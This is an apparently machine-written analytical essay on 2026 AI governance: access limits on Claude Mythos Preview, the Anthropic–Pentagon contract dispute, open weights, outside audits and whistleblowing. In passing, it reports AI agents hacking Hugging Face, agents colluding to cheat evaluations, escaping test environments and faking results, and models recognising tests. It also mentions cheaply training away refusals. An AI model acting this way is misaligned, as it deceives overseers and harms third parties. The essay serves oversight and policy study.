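A company can decide not to train a model without knowing how it would have behaved. In general, the earlier a rule takes effect, the fewer things have to go right afterwards. But an early rule also has a bigger downside, because the company gives up the model's benefits before it knows whether the danger was real.

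Holding back a release protects people less than it seems to. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. Deadlines for reporting incidents can also start late. OpenAI did not trace that attack to its own tests until about six days after Hugging Face had cut it off, so if a law had required a report within three days of discovery, the three days would have started only then.

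Rules for companies still need some technology, such as tests of what a model can do, logs and secure computers. These are easier to build than a guarantee about how a model will behave, but somebody has to make the company use them. A voluntary promise leaves that to the company, which can abandon the promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Applying rules to the company instead of the model replaces an unsolved technical problem with a problem of incentives, which governments have long experience of handling, with mixed results.

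### Limited access: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but restricted access because the model was too good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so none of the policy's thresholds required these measures.

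By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Anthropic limited later Mythos models to vetted organisations as well. Announcements on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page show that Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time. Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations when the US government lifted export controls on the model.

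Outsiders at first had little way to judge whether the danger was real. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that nobody else could evaluate the model. Britain's AI Security Institute did test it, and in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* the institute reported a step up over earlier models, especially in multi-stage simulated attacks. But Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

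The broadest independent assessment is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguished two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were looking at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

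The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had also started spending far more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch thought Mythos Preview's real advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

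Epoch's distinction makes the restriction look more justified, because Anthropic was withholding exploit writing, the skill that had clearly improved sharply and the one attackers would most want. It also makes the restriction's benefits look less certain. The 10,000 flaws may be due as much to $100 million in credits as to the model, and finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it.

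Limiting access reduced the number of uses and let Anthropic choose the users, but it did not make the model more reliable. At a failure rate of 0.03%, reducing uses from 10 million to 100,000 cuts the expected failures from 3,000 to 30. The protection weakens as more organisations get access. If each has a 1% chance each year of letting an attacker use its account, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Anthropic can cancel a stolen account, which is a large advantage over trying to recover stolen weights.

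The restriction also lasted only as long as competitors lagged behind. GPT-6 Astra, which scored perfectly on one of the benchmarks in Epoch's index, reached customers in September, five months later. OpenAI also reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group, but Anthropic's decision did not oblige it to. One company's access limit can give other people time to prepare. Whether five months was enough depends on how quickly the world's software makers, including the many never on Anthropic's list, install fixes.

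### Contract terms: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested a different kind of rule, one that limits what a customer may do with a model it already has. Judge Rita Lin set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had special versions called Claude Gov. The usage policy for Claude Gov was looser than the public one and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

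In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on weapons and surveillance. It doubted Claude's reliability in weapons and argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

The government's response went well beyond ending a contract. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company, even on unrelated work, and he formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

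Michael had justified the designation by warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that it could. The company could not change a deployed model, shut it down or see what the military asked it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reported that she had made the same point in March, when she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude".

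The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, which only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review. The court refused to suspend that designation in April and upheld it two to one on 25 September. The two courts applied different definitions. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system or maliciously tamper with it. The appeals court held that the second law requires only that any person might manipulate a product to deny its use. No bad motive is needed, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

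Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not mean a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" to count as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to choose between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and risking a designation, as Anthropic did. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now both decisions stand, so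 the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the wider government ban no longer applies.

Technical uncertainty about AI helped the government. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using an old one forever. At the hearing in May, two of the judges had already suggested that unpredictable tools and a loss of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If nobody can inspect a model and rule out hidden behaviour, a buyer has to trust whoever trained it. But this is true of every supplier, so it can't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

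The Pentagon has a serious case in the contract dispute. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Few people would want a general to wait for a software company's approval during an attack. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a company may decline military business but shouldn't hold "a private veto over lawful operations", because voters can't remove its executives. This supports the Pentagon's right to buy elsewhere, but not barring its contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

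### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the ban. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) claims the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and much of the published wording forbids only what other rules already forbid. For instance, the contract stops the system from directing autonomous weapons by itself only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so that clause forbids nothing where no such rule exists. The Decoder made a similar criticism of the phrase "all lawful purposes".

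OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the government can't loosen the limits by changing them. The published text supports this for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date, but the clause about human control has no date. On 2 March, amid a backlash from users, OpenAI announced an addition to the contract barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

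OpenAI's means of enforcement are stronger than its wording. It runs the models in the cloud, controls the filters around them, and has security-cleared engineers working with the government. It can therefore check for some violations and block them, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. OpenAI also argues that a cloud deployment can't power fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on the device itself. That seems too strong, since a drone with a reliable data link could in principle be controlled by a model in a data centre.

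The comparison also weakens the Pentagon's stated reason for distrusting Anthropic. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's live filters, even though a company that runs such filters has more power to interrupt a military operation than one that has handed over its model.

### What a usage policy enforces

How much a developer can do about misuse depends on where the model runs.

| What the developer can do | On servers it controls | Inside a customer's systems, as with Claude Gov | After releasing the weights |
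|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | Yes | No | No |
| Block a request with a live filter | Yes | No | No |
| Rely on trained refusals | Partly | Partly | Only until someone trains them away |
| Correct a fault | Yes, for everyone | Only by supplying a new model | Only for people who switch to a new version |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Only if the customer cooperates | No |

Once a customer controls deployment, a usage policy is a promise by the customer, with the same weaknesses as the promises companies make to the public. The chance of detecting a breach is low, and the main penalty is that the developer stops supplying new versions or ends the contract. OpenAI also names termination as its remedy. Even asking how a model was used can hurt the developer. After reports that Claude had been used in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Michael complained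 that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the model's use. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but the question still became part of the case against the company.

Refusals trained into a model work without anyone monitoring its use, but the model can't verify who is asking. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the standard commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix this. It is far easier to distinguish a disease researcher from a poisoner by contract than through trained refusals.

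A clause can be useful even if nobody can enforce it technically. The Pentagon fought for months to remove two such clauses, which suggests it thought they mattered. Large institutions have lawyers who read contracts and employees who can object or go to the press, so a written limit may deter some uses even when the supplier can't see how its system is used. Criminal gangs have no such lawyers, so usage policies are most useful with customers who would mostly behave well anyway and least useful with the people developers fear most.

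Anthropic's refusal kept Claude from being used for the two purposes the company had ruled out, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from pursuing them with another model. By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, MeriTalk reports. In July 2025 it had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The public argument over Anthropic's refusal probably helped bring about the tighter surveillance wording in OpenAI's contract.

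### Released weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The download includes the refusals trained into the weights, but usually not the developer's filters, which are separate programs running on its own servers. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, which is how Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 chat models in 2023 for less than $200. The developer can publish a corrected version, but every copy of the old one keeps working. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer usually doesn't know who has the model.

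Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data and test the model on the assumption that attackers will strip out its refusals. After release, society has to rely on protections outside the model, such as faster software repairs or checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. A company can release withheld weights later but can't take back released ones, which is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence before a release of weights than before a hosted launch.

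Open-weight developers reply that secrecy and concentrated power are dangers too. Mistral made this argument to Axios when it defended its low safety grade. Both of the year's disputes lend it some support. Anthropic alone decided which organisations would get early help from Mythos Preview, and outsiders who doubted its claims could not run the model. Open models helped them check some of those claims. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, which is one reason Epoch doubted that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding such flaws.

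The Pentagon dispute supports the worry about concentrated power less clearly. With open weights, no company could have interrupted a military operation, and no government could have cut off a customer by pressuring the supplier. But no company could have refused to take part in mass surveillance either. Releasing weights shifts power from the developer to whoever has enough computers and skilled staff, as governments do.

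Scrutinizing a model doesn't always require releasing it, because the developer can give selected researchers deep access. Those researchers then depend on the developer's permission, which is a real drawback. For a model that adds little to what attackers can already do, the benefits of openness probably outweigh the loss of control. The case for openness is much weaker when a model is far more capable than others, as Mythos Preview was at writing exploits.

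### Medicine and aviation

Other industries have had effective rules for products that nobody fully understood. Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe before they sell it, but not to explain how it works. Regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still debate how it works. A company tests a drug on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then usually thousands, and the regulator can stop the trials at any stage. After approval, doctors report side effects that the trials were too small to find. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

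These rules put the burden of proof on the seller. A product stays off the market if the evidence is missing, so the rules restrict more when less is known. This is the best answer to the claim that policy without technical control is empty, because such rules don't require anyone to control the drug or understand it completely.

The evidence is harder to get for a general AI model than for a drug. A regulator approves a drug at particular doses for particular conditions, and the patients in the trial resemble the patients who will take it. A general assistant has no fixed list of uses to test. It may also detect that it is being tested, and people can search through millions of prompts for one that makes it dangerous. Drug trials don't have these two problems. Models also change faster than drugs. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 after about eleven weeks, less time than many drug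 trials need to enrol their patients.

Aviation seems closer, because its certifiers do ask for extremely low failure rates. For a fault that would destroy an airliner, the usual target is about one in a billion flight hours. Instead of flying a billion hours to check, engineers measure how often each part fails and add backups. If three independent systems each fail once in a thousand hours, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A language model has no parts with separately measured failure rates, and copies of the same model make poor backups because one trick can work on all of them. For aircraft software, certifiers expect the manufacturer to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it, rather than rely on failure rates. In a trained model, no one can identify the numbers that carry out a requirement such as not helping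 a poisoner.

A drug regulator can also order a recall, and most of the harm from a bad pill falls on the person who takes it. An AI company can do something like a recall by withdrawing a model it hosts, but it cannot take back weights it has released. The victims of a cyberattack also never chose to use the model that helped cause it.

Regulators could still borrow from drug regulation the burden of proof, the gradual widening of access and the duty to report harm, especially for narrower uses where a developer can specify what the system is for. Anthropic's usage policy already resembles a drug label, since it rules out "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". American doctors may prescribe a drug for conditions that are not on its label, and the Pentagon wanted much the same freedom with Claude. The expansion of Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations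 to about 200 somewhat resembled a staged drug trial. Anthropic worked with the US government before the expansion but designed the stages itself, whereas a drug regulator sees the trial results and can stop the company from continuing.

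## How outsiders can check what a company says

A drug regulator can demand a company's trial results and stop its trials, but outsiders checking an AI company's claims mostly rely on what the company agrees to show them. How much they need to see depends on whether they are checking that the company followed its procedure, that a test result is accurate, or that the system is under control.

| Claim | Evidence | Access | What could still be wrong |
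|---|---|---|---|
| The company followed its procedure | Dated reports, approvals, minutes of decisions | Internal documents, interviews with staff | The procedure may be weak |
| A test result is accurate | The questions, the scoring code, records of every run | The model, raw logs, a chance to repeat the test | The test may not resemble real use |
| The system is under control | Behaviour in use, attempts to defeat the safeguards, past incidents, causes in training | The model with and without safeguards, complete logs, training records, security systems | Failures may be rare, or the model may recognise tests |

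Anthropic's review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy shows how checking procedure differs from checking accuracy. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Finding the delay required only comparing dates, while finding the missing techniques required understanding the tests. The missing techniques mattered more, because without them a dangerous model can look weak. Anthropic judged that none of the shortfalls had posed more than minimal risk.

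An accurate result can also mislead if the company chooses which results to report. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing a test, and the company runs the test ten times. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. An outsider who examines only the run that passed will find nothing wrong with it, and would need the records of the other nine to see that the pass is weak evidence that the model is safe.

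The outsider also needs to know that the company released the model it tested. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, can help because changing a single number in the file produces a different code. If the tested weights and the released weights have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. But the hash doesn't cover the filters or the system prompt, and someone still has to confirm which file the company's servers are running.

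A sensible procedure and accurate tests don't guarantee control. By 7 July 2026, an auditor at OpenAI could have ticked off an alert, a response and a repair on a checklist, but the company's agents attacked Hugging Face four days later.

### What companies publish and what governments test

A system card gives outsiders specific statements to challenge. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, began with a passage in OpenAI's card. But the company chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what to publish. Anthropic's Risk Reports contain more of the reasoning behind its decisions, though Williams and Freund point out that these reports also rely largely on self-reporting.

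Anthropic has also asked one of its models to review a Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. A model can read far more of this material than a human visitor could, and it might well catch mistakes. But its review isn't an outside check, because Anthropic trained the model and the report is partly about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

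Government institutes are more independent because they have no product to sell. Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test some models before release. Governments also know things about weapons that companies don't. The institutes can sometimes test a model with its safeguards off, as AISI did with Claude Mythos 5.2. They learn about the model's abilities and behaviour from these tests, but much less about how the company makes decisions or protects the weights.

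Their access has depended largely on the companies' cooperation, and neither institute can veto a release. Their published findings may also be incomplete. AISI identified one model in its December research only by a code name, so readers can't tell whose product the warning concerns. Money also limits them. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that some people planning a new industry standards body doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests.

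### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has done some of the most detailed outside reviews. METR (2025) conducted a pilot review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. It received the unredacted text, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR published reviews of both versions.

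The reviews partly solve the problem of trade secrets. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see, and it also assessed Anthropic's decisions about what to remove from the public version. Readers still can't examine the missing passages, but they can learn whether someone who has read them thinks they matter.

METR reviewed an argument that Anthropic had written. A reviewer in that position can find a bad inference more easily than a danger the company never considered. Building an independent case for or against the model's safety would take more time and access.

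The reviews also arrived late. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its assessment of the automated research claims in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but Anthropic had announced the more capable Mythos Preview a month earlier. Outsiders can learn a lot about a company's reasoning from such a review, but it can't influence a release that has already happened.

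### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI allowed outsiders an unusually close look at the July break-in. METR reports that two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They spoke to staff and received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning.

The limits on the investigation were just as unusual. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked for an analysis only of events between 7 and 13 July, which left out the agents' first messages in May and the rest of their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, said the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.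 The investigators could describe what the agents did and why, but the agreement kept them from assessing whether OpenAI had regained control.

They took no payment from OpenAI. But they used about $400,000 of its API credits (prepaid use of its models), according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. The AI agents that helped them had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers".

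OpenAI could also remove material from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. That statement is useful because a company that cut an important finding would have to let the investigators say so.

In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Another noted that the investigators could not run the model responsible for most of the activity, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. A third reader defended OpenAI, pointing out that the company had planned a two-day visit and then invited the team back twice.

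The first reader's verdict goes too far, since the report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI and openly describes the restrictions. But the worry about future access is reasonable, because an investigator who may need OpenAI's permission again next year has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks them to be.

In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Since the break-in, it has asked for much more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.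 These researchers would be able to run the models and analyse the training data, so they could test an explanation of an incident instead of only reading about it.

### Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers

Anthropic has written some of these arrangements into its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must commission an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. A report on a highly capable model needs no outside reviewer if Anthropic publishes enough of it, on the theory that anyone can then review it, although no one is required to.

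Version 3.2 partly fills this gap by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers. The Trust can request a review of all or part of any Risk Report without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. The reviewers need the Trust's approval, and Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly, which makes it more likely to know when to request a review. But these reviews can be private, and the policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to follow their recommendations.

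Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people can't be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone there. Anthropic also says it will avoid teams that depend entirely on it and similar companies for their success. It must give reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board, and it asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

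These terms give reviewers more freedom than METR had at OpenAI in August, at least on paper, but they don't make approval a condition of release. Anthropic says it will work toward having reviews finished before the board and Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass every year with safeguards that don't work. In the chemical industry, outside certification of procedures had no discernible effect on emissions.

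### From checking claims to auditing companies

Much of the current work on AI audits goes back to a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argued that statements of principle were not enough and that developers should make claims others could verify. It proposed outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, shared records of incidents, and audit trails that document how a developer built and tested a system. It also called for better ways to measure computing power. With such measurements, outsiders could have checked OpenAI's later promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety.

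Brundage, who worked at OpenAI when the paper came out, later left and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that wants outside audits to become universal. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes its aim as stopping AI companies from grading their own work. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute launched in January 2026 alongside a long paper with co-authors from dozens of organisations.

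*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need "deep, secure access to non-public information". They would examine the whole organisation, including its information security, how it makes safety decisions and the models that only employees use. This would cover some of the largest gaps in pre-release testing. For instance, a test of OpenAI's public products would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

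The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, which the paper recommends as a baseline for frontier AI generally, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they monitor continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Without such labels, a company could describe both a two-day visit and a year of continuous monitoring as "independently audited".

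Auditors also have to guard against deception, which Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker's cheating on emissions tests. An AI company could similarly give auditors a safer model than it gives customers. A model could also behave better during an audit without anyone at the company intending it. Surprise inspections and hashes help against a dishonest company, but they do little about a model that detects an auditor's questions.

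Some company leaders now accept deeper access in principle. Amodei has called for evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", and Elon Musk wants rival companies to test one another's models, Rubio-Licht reports. Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have reasons to exaggerate what they find and to learn how the other company's model works.

Skilled auditors without ties to the industry are scarce. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call for a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. One member of their writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, but they show how easily people go from studying AI companies to working for them.

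### A standards body run by the companies

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the industry would pay for the body and the federal government would oversee it. It would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of selling a model. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, and Altman preferred an international forum to certify countries and companies. Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have his version running "before year-end".

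In mid-September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), they had wanted federal involvement, but a draft White House order didn't win enough support within the administration. 李 adds that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it.

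The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. If it did that well, it could settle disputes before a model came out, including ones like the dispute over OpenAI's "ambiguous" wording. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself. They expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round. Some people in the industry feared it would shut competitors out of writing the standards.

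The body's possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, though the companies had not yet approached everyone on their list. Barnes has the right expertise, but the role would create a conflict of interest, because the body would accredit auditors and METR might be one of them.

The comparison with FINRA makes the current plan look stronger than it is. American brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal regulator oversees it. Stan reports that the AI companies have not said what enforcement powers their body would have. If it could neither punish members nor report them to a regulator, it would be more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme than FINRA.

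### Auditing a weak standard

An audit also can't be better than the standard it applies. Gallagher's example is a thin compliance document that Anthropic wrote for California's law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, Gallagher argues, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. The certificate would be accurate, but the public would learn little about the danger from it. An audit could even make matters worse if people took "compliant" to mean "safe".

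An independent non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting standards that auditors hold American companies to, so the companies don't set their own rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. Gallagher also describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for AI, in which government would set the desired outcomes and license private bodies to develop competing ways of achieving them. That would use the industry's expertise without letting each company set its own test, as long as the licensed bodies didn't compete by being lenient.

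Financial auditing has had this conflict of interest too, because companies choose and pay their auditors. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts. Congress then created a board to inspect auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to companies they audit.

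A financial auditor can confirm a company's bank balance with the bank. No outside party holds an equivalent record for an AI model, so nearly all the evidence about a model comes from the company or the model itself.

These are good reasons to write better standards, but auditing a flawed one can still help. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves a lot to judgement, yet an auditor applying it in February would have had to ask why GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the safeguards listed for its rating. Companies also find it harder to keep vague wording when an outsider has to decide what it means. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that testing must be backed by measures such as channels for reporting failed checks and a duty to fix the faults, or it may become "a checkbox exercise".

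### What insiders can reveal

Employees can see things a company would not show an auditor, such as whether managers rushed a test, ignored a warning or changed a report. The public learned from people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team, not from a system card, that the team had not received the computing power it was promised.

Employees who speak out can lose money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported on it. The following month, current and former employees of leading AI companies pointed out in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was legal.

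Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. Its staff can report suspected breaches of the scaling policy anonymously and choose between at least two recipients, one of them an executive who doesn't answer to the policy's manager. The board gets quarterly updates, and Anthropic promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Since July, though, Anthropic has guaranteed access to the fully unredacted Risk Reports only to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, the reports went to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic made the change to protect very sensitive information, but fewer people can now notice if a public report is misleading.

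California's law goes further by protecting some employees who report concerns to the authorities, including concerns about catastrophic dangers, even if no other law has been broken. Its AI-specific protections cover people whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while doing other work may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

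Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment science, shared the fear about where AI was heading. He personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models low-risk.

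David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The pauses in August and September support its claim about slowing down. They don't settle whether its culture is broken, since a company with a bad culture can also stop work after a frightening incident.

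Resigning is a sacrifice, so it is good evidence that a person is sincere, but it is weaker evidence that they are right. Coxon's warning about extinction is a forecast, and working at Anthropic teaches someone more about the company than about the next ten years. Robinson's job gave him direct knowledge of how OpenAI produced its safety reports, so his testimony could be strong evidence about whether the company followed its procedures. But "broken" is a judgement, and outsiders would need particulars to check it, such as a warning that managers removed from a draft or a test that they cut short.

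Former employees may be unusually worried or unhappy, while current employees often own shares in the company and have reasons to keep quiet. Several insiders who independently describe the same event are therefore more convincing than one who describes a mood. Their accounts are most useful when someone can check them. For example, if a former employee says that staff dismissed an alert on a certain day, an auditor with access can ask for that day's logs.

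## What changes when a promise is legally binding

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. An employee in California who reports a broken safety promise may therefore be reporting a breach of state law. New York and the European Union have adopted rules with a similar design. All three build on documents the companies were already writing, so legislators didn't have to invent technical standards, but the companies still decide most of their own obligations to the public.

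### California's SB 53

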